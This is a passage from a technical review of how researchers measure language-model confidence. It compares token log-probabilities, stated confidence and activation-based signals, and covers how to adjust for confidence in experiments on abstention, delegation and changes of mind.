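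Studies also differ in when they ask the model for its confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had the model give its answer and a probability in the same reply. Kumaran and colleagues collected the answers, then showed each one to the model in a new prompt as its own earlier answer. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, also used a new prompt, but did not tell the model that it had written the text, to avoid bias.

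A model can also state its confidence before it answers. Each token depends only on the text before it, so this number is a forecast of whether the model will be right, not a judgement of a particular answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6 and "Sydney" with probability 0.4, but would classify "Sydney" as wrong after writing it. Before answering, it should state 60%. Afterwards, it should state nearly 100% if it wrote "Canberra" and nearly 0% if it wrote "Sydney".

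P(True), a measure from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), combines features of stated confidence and token probability. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "True" as the next token. If "True" has a probability of 0.72 and "False" has 0.18, rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives a P(True) of 0.80. The model judges an answer, as it does when it states its confidence, but the researcher needs logprobs because the measure is a token probability rather than a number the model writes.

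P(True) also differs from the probability of the answer itself. In the earlier example, the reply "Paris." had a probability of only 0.4 because the model could have given the same answer in other words. When shown "Paris." as a proposed answer, the model could still give "True" a probability close to 1.

### How much of stated confidence do log-probabilities explain?

Kumaran and colleagues measured the overlap between token probabilities and stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weights model from Google, on general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. In the first run, the model answered each question and rated its confidence. In the second, it saw each question with its earlier answer and rated that answer. The researchers told it not to reason before giving a rating, and always took its most likely output.

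They also calculated the average logprob of the answer's tokens in the first run. This correlated at 0.23 with the confidence stated in that run and at 0.29 with the confidence stated in the second. In regressions tested on held-out questions, it explained 4.9% of the variance in the first run's ratings and 8.4% in the second's. The ratings from the two runs correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.63.

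An average can hide one low-probability token, so the researchers tried five other summaries of the answer's logprobs. The table shows how much of the variance in the second run's ratings each explained.

| Summary of the answer's logprobs | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 10.1% |
| Average | 8.4% |
| First token | 7.0% |
| Variance across tokens | 5.1% |
| Last token | 3.9% |
| Highest | 2.5% |
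| All six together | 10.0% |

Inconsistent ratings can't account for such low figures. If the correlation of 0.63 means that 63% of the variance in the ratings is stable, the six summaries together still explain only about 16% of the stable part. This correction is rough because the two runs used different prompts, which may have caused some of the disagreement between them.

Logprobs and stated confidence predicted errors about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.75 for the average logprob and 0.71 for stated confidence. Two measures can both predict errors moderately well and still correlate weakly if they are wrong about different questions.

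Kumaran and colleagues infer that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of the answer than token probability does. The regressions alone support only the narrower conclusion that Gemma doesn't simply report the probability of the tokens it wrote. A model that reported the total probability of all replies with the same meaning would state 100% for "Paris." in the earlier example, not 40%. Its stated confidence would come entirely from its output probabilities but would correlate poorly with the logprobs of its words.

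The six summaries don't cover this possibility because they use only the tokens the model wrote. Semantic entropy or the probability of the second most likely answer would have been a harder test. The regressions are also linear, so they would underestimate a strongly curved relationship.

### What the model's activations add

Kumaran and colleagues also examined Gemma's activations, the numbers it computes at each token position in each of its 62 layers. They wanted to find out whether the model computes its confidence only when asked or has already done so by the end of its answer. In their prompt, a line break separates the answer from the request for a confidence rating. The model can't use later text, so its activations at the line break can't depend on that request.

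They first averaged the activations for 25 answers that the model rated "Almost certain" and for 25 that it rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference between the two averages represented confidence and not accuracy. Adding this difference to the activations at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting the difference lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. The same change at the final colon, where the model produces its rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Changing the activations at the token just after the line break had no effect.

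In another test, the researchers replaced the answer with uninformative average values, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in one layer, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. The researchers also copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse also held.

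The final tests examined where Gemma gets the information for its ratings. Preventing the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control test. With a shorter prompt, preventing the colon from drawing on the line break after the answer changed about 21%. This suggests that Gemma forms an assessment right after the answer and retrieves it when it gives a rating.

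Adding the activations at the line break to the six logprob summaries raised the explained variance by 38 percentage points. The size of this increase is less informative than it looks, because the activations produce the rating and so must contain whatever determines it, including anything the model derived from its own probabilities. In a regression with a different setting, activations at the same position explained about 75% of the variance. The tests that changed the activations are better evidence because they show that the information at the line break affects the rating.

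The best evidence against a simple readout is that changing the activations at the colon just before the answer had no effect on the stated confidence, even though the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token there. However, the information at the colon could still have reached the rating by another route. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, erasing the activations at the line break had no effect, probably because the chain of reasoning contained the same information.

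Most of the results held for a second question format, for mathematics problems and for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. But on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, copying activations between questions produced a trend in only one direction, and that trend was not statistically significant. Gemma gave mostly high ratings on these questions, which left little room for an effect. The evidence is therefore weakest for multiple-choice questions, where answer entropy is easiest to measure.

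### Do other models and tasks show the same gap?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers recorded the rescaled probability of the chosen option. Across individual questions, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.135. The options were fixed, so probability split between different wordings of the same answer can't explain the weak agreement.

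Averaging made the agreement between the two measures look stronger than it was. When the researchers averaged each measure over all the questions in each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. Much of this came from the difference between base and instruction-tuned models, since the tuned models tended to be higher on both measures. The correlation of the averages was 0.26 among the base models alone and approximately zero among the tuned models. An experimenter who checks agreement using only the average for each model or condition could therefore wrongly conclude that the measures are interchangeable.

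Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to how the scores are distributed. If a model states 9 out of 10 on nearly every question, its stated confidence can't follow differences in token probability. There are also few differences to follow if nearly all its token probabilities are close to 1, as they often were in the larger tuned models. The researchers describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, because many different internal values are stated as the same number. A wider spread of stated numbers was associated with a higher correlation between the two measures, but also with a larger average distance between them.

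The correlation across individual questions was slightly higher in instruction-tuned models than in base models (0.172 against 0.118), but the difference was not quite significant. The tuned models' stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 against 0.191 for the base models.

Zhang and colleagues also added criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the start of the prompt. All three raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability. Telling the model to base its stated confidence on its final-layer probabilities made no significant difference. Behavioural experiments often use praise or pressure as the manipulation, and such text could raise the stated confidence without making the answer more probable.

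The gap is similar in translation. Marashian and colleagues studied translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian by two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B. Human annotators had already marked the errors. The researchers asked each model to list doubtful passages, or to rate individual words or tokens with numbers or with labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The table shows the averages over the five languages for the word ratings. Error detection is measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged tokens that were errors.

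| Measure | Error detection, Aya23 | Error detection, Llama3-70B | Correlation with token probability, Aya23 | Correlation with token probability, Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Token entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | – | – |
| Stated number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Stated label for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

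All the measures detected errors better than chance, but none detected them well. The stated ratings did about as well as the token measures but were almost unrelated to them. Across all five elicitation methods and all languages, the ratings' rank correlations with token probability and entropy ranged from −0.14 to 0.19.

Competing wordings may explain part of this gap, because a sentence usually has several good translations.

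### When the protocol decides which measure looks better

Kim and Kang show that comparing token probability with stated confidence can give opposite results depending on which text researchers put before the answer when they compute its token probability. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which gives 20 combinations. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the judgement of the answer's correctness. They changed only the text before the answer and recomputed the token score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

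| Text before the answer | AUROC of token score | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| Question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| The same, with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.721 | 0.702 |
| The prompt that produced the answer, which also asks for a probability | 0.757 | 0.702 |

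Stated confidence looks much better in the first two rows and slightly worse in the last two, even though the answers are the same. Most of the change comes from the instruction to give a short guess, probably because a chat model would often reply in a full sentence without that instruction. In that case, the probability of a bare "Paris" depends partly on how likely the model is to be brief, which has little to do with whether Paris is correct.

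The prompt also affected calibration. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the token score was 0.149 with the bare question and 0.732 with the original prompt. The score was usually below the model's accuracy with the bare question and always above it with the original prompt, so which prompt gave better calibration depended on how often the model was right. The original prompt gave the better-calibrated token score in 8 of the 10 combinations where accuracy was above one half, and in none of those where it was below.

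With the bare question, the difference in ECE between the two measures had an average size of 0.304, and it changed by almost as much, 0.287 on average. In 8 of the 20 combinations, which measure was better calibrated changed, and the confidence intervals were narrow enough to support both results. Which measure had the better AUROC also changed in 8 combinations. The shift also appeared in larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

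The problem is smaller with multiple-choice questions. When the models were given the options and answered with a letter, the AUROC difference changed by only 0.043 on average, and which measure had the higher AUROC never changed. Even the simplest prompt in that format requires a letter, so the model's tendency to give short or long replies matters less.

The wording of the rated answer also affects stated confidence. Kim and Kang gave the models answers to rate without saying who had written them. On TriviaQA, the models gave the dataset's standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than an alternative correct form, but only 0.056 more than another model's plausible wrong answer. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. Telling the model who gave the answer can also matter. According to Kim and Kang,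 Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models are more confident in their own answer than in the same answer attributed to the user.

These effects may help explain why three earlier studies disagreed. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than answer probabilities estimated by sampling. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that agreement among sampled answers was better than stated confidence. Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better for less common questions.

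Each study compared stated confidence with something different. Tian and colleagues' result concerns calibration, which can favour either measure depending on the model's accuracy. Ni and colleagues read the token probabilities under a prompt that also asked for confidence. Token scores ranked answers best under that kind of prompt in Kim and Kang's experiment, which fits Ni and colleagues' more favourable conclusion about token probabilities. The difference in protocol is a plausible explanation for the studies' differing results, but nobody has yet tested it directly. Kim and Kang did not rerun the three studies, which also used different models and questions.

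Experimenters can avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring the token probability under the same prompt that produced the answer, and by reporting that prompt in full. They also need to refit any threshold or temperature when the prompt changes.

### Clustered numbers and digit averaging

Models tend to state the same few round numbers. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on 872 sentences from film reviews. It used only eight values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also concentrated on a few values, and a scale from 0 to 9 did not help. In Marashian and colleagues' experiment, both models could state any number from 0 to 1 but used only multiples of 0.1.

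The model states the same confidence for many questions, so a researcher who keeps only answers above some level of confidence cannot choose exactly how many to discard. In the film review test, discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. Reaching 98% meant discarding 39.7%, because the model had stated no confidence value in between.

The probabilities of the digits contain more detail than the digits themselves. When a model writes "95", it also gives some probability to other first digits and other second digits. Merdjanovska and colleagues average over them:

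$$\hat c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_1=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_2=d)$$

Here $x_1$ is the first digit and $x_2$ the second. Suppose a model writes "95" with these probabilities:

| Position | Digits and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| First digit | 9: 0.70, 8: 0.25, 7: 0.05 |
| Second digit, after "9" | 5: 0.80, 8: 0.10, 0: 0.10 |

The first digit contributes 10 × (9 × 0.70 + 8 × 0.25 + 7 × 0.05), or 86.5. The second contributes 5 × 0.80 + 8 × 0.10, or 4.8. The average is 91.3. On another question, the model might also write "95", but with a probability of 0.98 on 9 as the first digit and 0.02 on 8. If the second digit has the same probabilities, the average is 94.6. The stated confidence is the same for both questions, but the second has a higher average.

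The formula is an approximation because it uses the second-digit probabilities that follow "9" even for numbers that begin with 8 or 7. An API usually returns only the probabilities that follow "9". The error is usually small, because the second digit changes the result by at most 9 points. In the first example, the exact average would be 91.2 if the second digit averaged 4.5 after "8" and 5 after "7".

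The formula mishandles a rating of 100 if the model writes numbers one digit at a time, because it counts the leading 1 as 10. If a model gives a probability of 0.8 to "95" and 0.2 to "100", the true average is 96 but the formula gives 79. A scale that ends at 99 avoids this error.

The gains were mixed. On the film review test, Qwen3-32B's confidence took 630 different values instead of eight, and the researchers could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. The table gives averages over four classification datasets. The area under the accuracy–rejection curve is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the researcher progressively discards the least confident ones.

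| Measure | Area under accuracy–rejection curve | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 |
| Average over digits | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 |
| Average of four sampled statements | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 |

Averaging mainly separates questions that would otherwise get the same confidence score. It hardly changes calibration, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on "95" gets an average near 95 even if it is right only 70% of the time. If logprobs aren't available, a researcher can instead average several sampled confidence statements, which worked about as well but used four times as many tokens.

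In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) get the distribution without the two-digit approximation. They read the logits of the tokens for every permitted number, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 9, and apply the softmax to those alone. This gives a probability $q_i$ for each number $i$, from which a researcher could compute an exact average. The method is simplest when the vocabulary has one token for each number.

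Li and colleagues do not use the distribution for averaging, but to train models to state better numbers. For an answer with correctness *y* (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and a scale from 0 to *N*, they minimise

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

Putting probability on high numbers raises the loss when an answer is wrong, as does putting it on low numbers when the answer is right. Over many similar questions, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its actual chance of being right. After training, the expected calibration error (ECE) averaged over five question sets fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model, from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model and from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model.

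Training therefore improves calibration, while averaging barely changes it. But a perfectly trained model would put all its probability on one number, so averaging would add nothing. Training also changes the model, which makes it less useful to an experimenter who wants to study how the original behaves.

### Two views of one state, or two states?

The weak correlations have two possible explanations. A model may have a single internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, which token probability and stated confidence both measure badly. Token probability would be noisy because different wordings of the same answer compete, and stated confidence because the numbers cluster around a few values. Alternatively, the two may measure different things. For example, token probability might reflect how much weight the model assigns to an answer while generating it, and stated confidence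 how it rates that answer afterwards.

The figures for Gemma 3 27B allow a rough check. Suppose that a single state produces all the correlations between stated confidence (*S*), average logprob (*T*) and correctness (*Y*). The correlation between any two of them is then the product of their correlations with the state. It follows that the state accounts for this share of the variance in stated confidence:

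$$\frac{r_{ST}\,r_{SY}}{r_{TY}}$$

The correlation $r_{ST}$ is 0.29. Gemma answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and if the scores are normally distributed, the AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.75 correspond to an $r_{SY}$ of about 0.31 and an $r_{TY}$ of about 0.37. These correlations imply that about 24% of the variance in stated confidence comes from the shared state. But about 63% of the variance was stable between the two runs, so well over a third of the total variance is stable but doesn't come from the shared state.

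This is evidence against the idea that stated confidence is just one state plus random noise. The stable remainder could come from a second assessment of the answer, or from a habit, such as stating higher numbers for certain topics. The activation tests make a separate assessment more plausible for Gemma. Behavioural tests could show whether that assessment also affects what a model does, for example by measuring whether stated confidence predicts abstention after controlling for token probability, or whether self-reports match a model's choices in Ackerman's Delegate Game.

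If token probabilities and stated confidence reflect the same internal state, both are weak proxies for it, and combining them should work better than using either alone. If they reflect two different states, a researcher who controls for one, however precisely, can still have conditions that differ in the other.

Substituting one measure for the other is risky in both cases. Stated confidence accounts for about 8% of the variance in log-probability when the correlation is 0.29, and about 2% when it is 0.135. Controlling for stated confidence therefore removes very little of the variation in token probability.

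To find out how easily an objection could change an answer, a researcher needs the probabilities of the competing answers. If logprobs aren't available, repeated sampling approximates these probabilities better than stated confidence does. Stated confidence is the right measure when the experiment is about what the model tells its users. Praise and criticism can raise it, so the researcher should collect it in a baseline measurement, without the text that the experiment is testing.

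## How do experiments adjust for a model's confidence?

Researchers can use a baseline measurement of confidence as a covariate, a variable included in an analysis to account for its influence. Many experiments on language models don't need one, because a model keeps no memory between separate calls. Researchers can therefore ask the same question in every condition and use each question as its own control. Psychologists can rarely do this with people, who remember their earlier answers.

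### Running the same question in every condition

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model changes its answer more often after rude objections than after polite ones. The researcher asks 500 questions and objects to each answer in two separate conversations, once politely and once rudely.

| | Gives way to rude objection | Resists rude objection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to polite objection | 130 | 20 | 150 |
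| Resists polite objection | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Total | 180 | 320 | 500 |

The model gives way to 36% of the rude objections and 30% of the polite ones. Both conditions contain the same questions, so the difference of 6 percentage points can't come from one set being harder. This within-item design is also more precise than using different questions in each condition, because the 430 questions with the same result in both conditions add little noise. The standard error of the difference is 1.7 points. With different questions it would be 3.0 points, and matching 1.7 would take about 1,600 questions per condition.

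A within-item design still needs a suitable control prompt, because almost any change of wording alters some answers. When Ackerman asked models the same questions again as part of a game, the models gave a different answer on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer, although nothing in the game gave them a reason to change.

The Second Chance Game uses a control version to account for answers a model would have changed anyway. In both versions, the model sees a question it has answered before, but not its earlier answer, and has to choose again. The main prompt tells the model that its answer was wrong, while the control prompt says that the answer was lost in transmission. Only changes beyond the control rate count towards the score. If a model changes 25% of its answers in the control version and 50% in the main one, the increase is 25 of a possible 75 percentage points, so it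 scores one third.

Baseline confidence matters when the conditions contain different questions, as in the earlier comparison of medicine and geography. It also matters when a researcher compares models, because a question that is easy for one may be hard for another. Finally, confidence can be a rival explanation for a result. If a model declines to answer obscure questions, the cause may be signs of obscurity in the text or the model's own uncertainty, and the researcher needs to measure both to tell them apart.

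### Regression, interaction terms and partial correlation

Regression adjustment estimates how much two conditions would differ if confidence were the same in both. For an outcome with two possible values, such as whether the model changes its answer, researchers usually use logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of the outcome:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{change})}{1-P(\text{change})} = b_0 + b_1 M + b_2 L + b_3 M L$$

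Here *M* is 1 for a medical question and 0 for a geography question, and *L* is the log-odds of the model's original answer, measured before any objection. The coefficient $b_1$ is the effect of the topic, and $b_2$ is the effect of confidence. The last term, an interaction, lets the effect of confidence differ between topics.

In the earlier example, an objection lowered the logit of the original answer by 1 regardless of topic. At a sampling temperature of 1, the model changes 13% of its answers on typical geography questions, where its confidence is 0.95, and 69% on typical medical questions, where it is 0.55. The log-odds of a change are 1 − *L* in both topics, so a regression on enough data would give $b_0$ = 1, $b_2$ = −1 and zero for the other two coefficients. The topic has no effect after adjustment, although the raw rates differ by 56 percentage points.

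Now suppose that confidence has only half as strong an effect on medical answers as on geography answers, so that $b_3$ is 0.5. At a confidence of 0.5, the model changes 73% of its answers in both topics. At 0.95, it changes 38% of medical answers but only 13% of geography answers. A single adjusted difference would hide this pattern. With an interaction in the equation, $b_1$ is the effect of the topic only at a confidence of 0.5, where *L* is zero. Researchers often subtract the average of *L* first, so that $b_1$ is the effect at the average *L*.

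In within-item data, each question appears in several conditions, so its results are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the standard errors too small. The researcher can account for this by grouping the results by question or by giving each question its own intercept. Separate intercepts absorb everything that stays constant for a question, including its baseline confidence, so $b_2$ drops out of the equation. The interaction remains and shows whether the manipulation works better on questions where the model was unsure.

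Partial correlation expresses a similar adjustment as a number between −1 and 1. The researcher predicts two variables from the controls, keeps the part of each that the controls fail to predict, and correlates these remainders. With a single control *Z*, the result is

$$r_{XY\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{XY}-r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}}$$

Suppose a model's entropy correlates at 0.40 with its decision to pass on a question, and both correlate at 0.50 with the length of the question. Controlling for length gives a partial correlation of (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.20, which is half the original correlation.

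Both methods require each topic to include questions on which the model has similar confidence. If the model's confidence were above 0.8 on every geography question and below 0.7 on every medical one, the regression would have to extend each topic's curve into a range where that topic has no data. Plotting the confidence values for both topics before fitting anything reveals this problem.

### Does low confidence explain abstention?

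Kumaran and colleagues tested confidence against rival explanations for why a model abstains. They measured GPT-4o's baseline confidence during its first run through the 1,000 questions and calibrated it by temperature scaling. The model had no option to abstain in that run, so the decision to abstain could not affect the measurement.

The researchers added three kinds of covariates. The difficulty score was the share of correct answers in 20 further GPT-4o runs, with the options in different orders. A retrieval score measured how closely text from Wikipedia matched the question. Ten numbers summarised the question's wording and topic. These came from a sentence-embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar sentences have similar lists.

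They first fitted a logistic regression for each predictor alone. Pseudo-*R*² measures how much better a regression fits than one that predicts the same abstention rate for every question.

| Predictor | Pseudo-*R*² |
|---|---|
| Baseline confidence | 0.106 |
| Difficulty | 0.019 |
| Ten embedding numbers | 0.017 |
| Retrieval score | 0.005 |

The coefficient on confidence was −4.87 when confidence was the only predictor and −5.26 with all the covariates included. If GPT-4o had been reacting to difficulty or topic, as measured here, rather than to confidence, the coefficient should have moved towards zero.

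A coefficient of −4.87 means that raising confidence by 0.1 lowers the log-odds of abstaining by 0.487. This multiplies the odds by *e* to the power of −0.487, or 0.61. The effect on the abstention rate depends on the starting point:

| Abstention rate before | Odds before | Odds after | Abstention rate after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.00 | 5.53 | 84.7% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 38.1% | 11.9 |
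| 10% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 6.4% | 3.6 |

Kumaran and colleagues report that abstention falls by about 12 percentage points when confidence rises by 0.1. This holds only where the model is about equally likely to answer or abstain. The logistic curve is steepest at that 50% point, where its slope is a quarter of the coefficient, so the change is 4.87/4 × 0.1, or about 0.12.

The estimated confidence at which GPT-4o abstains half the time is about 77%, but this estimate is less certain than that of the slope. The regression with all the covariates gives 77% when the covariates are at their average values, but the regression on confidence alone, whose intercept is 2.75, gives 2.75/4.87, or 56%. The higher figure is more plausible because GPT-4o's average calibrated confidence must have been close to its accuracy of 64%, and it abstained on more than half of the questions, so the halfway point should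 be above 64%.

The other models in the study had similar slopes but different halfway points. After adjustment for difficulty, the coefficients were −5.57 for Gemma 3 27B, −5.46 for DeepSeek-V3 and −4.51 for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The halfway points were 38%, 74% and 68%, respectively. At the same confidence of 60%, Gemma would usually answer and DeepSeek would usually abstain. A study that pools several models therefore needs a separate intercept for each.

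Temperature scaling also made confidence a better covariate. With the other covariates included, pseudo-*R*² for GPT-4o was 0.153 with scaled probabilities and 0.063 with raw ones. Raw probabilities bunch together near 1, and scaling spreads them out. With two options, a temperature of 4.1 turns 0.99 and 0.9999 into 0.75 and 0.90. This hardly changes the ranking, but it changes the distances between values, which also affect a regression. A researcher without calibration data could use log-odds, which also spread out the high values.

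The covariates don't rule out every other explanation. The ten embedding numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the full embeddings, so GPT-4o may have reacted to features of the questions that those numbers missed. The retrieval score was zero for 320 questions because the search found no usable text. Even with every covariate included, the regression left most of the variation in abstention unexplained.

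### Changing confidence from inside

A regression can't show that confidence causes abstention, because an unmeasured feature of the questions might affect both. Kumaran and colleagues therefore used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B. As in the earlier study of stated confidence, they added or subtracted a difference in activations, this time between 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred one only slightly. All 50 answers were correct. They tested the effect of steering on 500 other questions.

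Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The answers it gave were 59.2% accurate at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% accurate at the high-confidence extreme, as expected if the model was less sure of the extra answers. Every question appeared at every strength of steering, so differences between questions can't explain the result.

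The steering may have changed only the model's readiness to abstain, not its confidence. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option. The abstention option had an average probability of 0.12 in one group and 0.27 in the other, so the difference in activations may partly represent abstention itself.

The experiment also included a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured intermediate step. About 67% of the effect passed through a shift of probability from abstention to the real answers, and 26% through a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. Adjusting for difficulty raised the larger share to 71%. But this shift includes the change in the abstention option's probability, and Gemma always gave its most likely output, so it abstained whenever that option had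 the highest probability. The intermediate step was therefore almost the same as the outcome. Because this made a large share likely from the start, the change in abstention rates is stronger evidence than the 67%.

In another test, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, and ran each question at 11 thresholds from 0% to 100%. For GPT-4o, adding baseline confidence to a regression of abstention on the threshold raised pseudo-*R*² from 0.11 to 0.24. A one-point increase in confidence offset an increase of about 1.8 points in the threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was much more cautious than the instruction required. At a confidence of 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 46%, although the instruction called for an answer at any threshold below 80%.

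### Stated confidence as a separate predictor

Controlling for token probability doesn't control for everything one might call confidence. Kumaran and colleagues added each model's stated confidence in its baseline answer as a predictor in their regressions for free abstention. The table gives pseudo-*R*² for each combination of predictors.

| Model | Covariates only | With token probability | With stated confidence | With both |
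|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Each measure improved the prediction for every model, even when the other was included. Stated confidence therefore predicts at least one behaviour, abstention, after controlling for token probability.

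Stated confidence did this even though it predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60. Token probability had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.75 on the same questions. The highest, 0.75, was for GPT-4o and is well below the 0.90 that the paper reports from the questions used for calibration. The paper doesn't explain the gap, and fitting a single temperature shouldn't produce one, so 0.75 is the safer figure for planning an experiment.

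In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) interprets stated confidence as a readout of how ready a model is to commit to an answer, while log-probabilities follow the evidence for the answer. If so, a measure that is nearly useless for detecting errors can still be an important covariate in a study of model behaviour, and testing it only by its AUROC would miss this.

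Gemma's activations just before its baseline answer predicted whether it would later abstain, even after the researchers adjusted for token probability and stated confidence (AUROC 0.77). Also adjusting for the probabilities of all four options, their entropy and the margin lowered the AUROC only to 0.75. The researchers don't know what the remaining information is. An experiment that adjusts for token probability and stated confidence can therefore still have conditions that differ in some internal state that affects abstention.

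### The Delegate Game

Ackerman studied a similar decision without asking models about their confidence. In his Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. The teammate is fictional, and the prompt includes a made-up record of how often it was right on 50 earlier questions. A model that can use its own uncertainty should keep the questions it finds easy and delegate those it finds hard.

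Models could also delegate questions that merely look hard. To account for this, Ackerman controlled for the subject or type of question, the length of the text, the share of characters that aren't letters and, in one dataset, human difficulty ratings. For models that return token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then computed partial correlations between the model's decision and two measures from a baseline test without a teammate.

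| Baseline measure | Question sets | Highest partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was correct | Four | 0.3 |
| Answer entropy | Two, multiple-choice only | Nearly 0.5 |

In most of the models with token probabilities, entropy correlated significantly with delegation on both question sets. The correlations tended to be higher in newer models, but they were modest. Based on the squared correlations, correctness explained at most about 9% of the remaining variation in the decision, and entropy at most a little under 25%.

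Correctness probably gave lower figures because a model can be confident and wrong. A model that keeps a question because it is confident in a wrong answer has used its confidence properly, but the analysis counts this against it. Entropy avoids this problem, but it varies too little to be useful in models that reason before answering.

Ackerman preferred partial correlation to regression coefficients because its maximum is 1, but the maximum is usually lower for a decision with only two outcomes. If entropy were normally distributed and a model delegated exactly the half of the questions with the highest entropy, the correlation would be 0.80. If it delegated only the top tenth, the correlation would be 0.58, even though its decisions would still depend entirely on entropy. This affects comparisons between models because some tend to answer rather than delegate. OpenAI's models showed a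 significant bias towards answering in all but one of Ackerman's tests.

He also ran the analysis in reverse, measuring how well the surface signs of difficulty predicted delegation after controlling for entropy or correctness. These correlations were often at least as high as those for the models' own uncertainty. The signs were sometimes misleading. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation belonged to questions on which the model did better than average. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, despite being better at them.

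The partial correlations for entropy show that measured surface features can't fully explain delegation, and the reverse analysis shows that uncertainty can't either.

Ackerman also asked the same models directly how confident they were of answering each question correctly. Compared with the delegation decisions, these self-reports were in most cases more closely related to the surface signs and less closely related to entropy, so they seem to depend more on how hard a question looks. This is another reason to use token probabilities rather than stated confidence to control for difficulty.

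The correlation could still arise because a model recognises difficult questions by features that Ackerman didn't measure, or because its training taught it which topics it is bad at. Controlling for the model's estimate of what college-educated people would know could also make the reported correlation too low. If the model bases that estimate partly on its own uncertainty, adjusting for it removes some of the effect under study.

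Another possibility is that likely answers and the option to delegate compete for probability as the next token. A highly probable answer would then make delegation less likely without the model separately assessing its confidence. Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model only says whether it wants to answer, and sees the question again if it says yes. The correlations with entropy were smaller but generally remained, so competition between tokens may explain part of the result but not all of it.

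Delegating more often when uncertain isn't necessarily useful. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team was more accurate than both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

### Confidence and changes of mind

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) combined a within-item design with a baseline measurement. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city and computed its confidence from the logits, scaled with a temperature of 3.3. In a second prompt, they gave the model advice, supposedly from another language model, and asked for a final answer.

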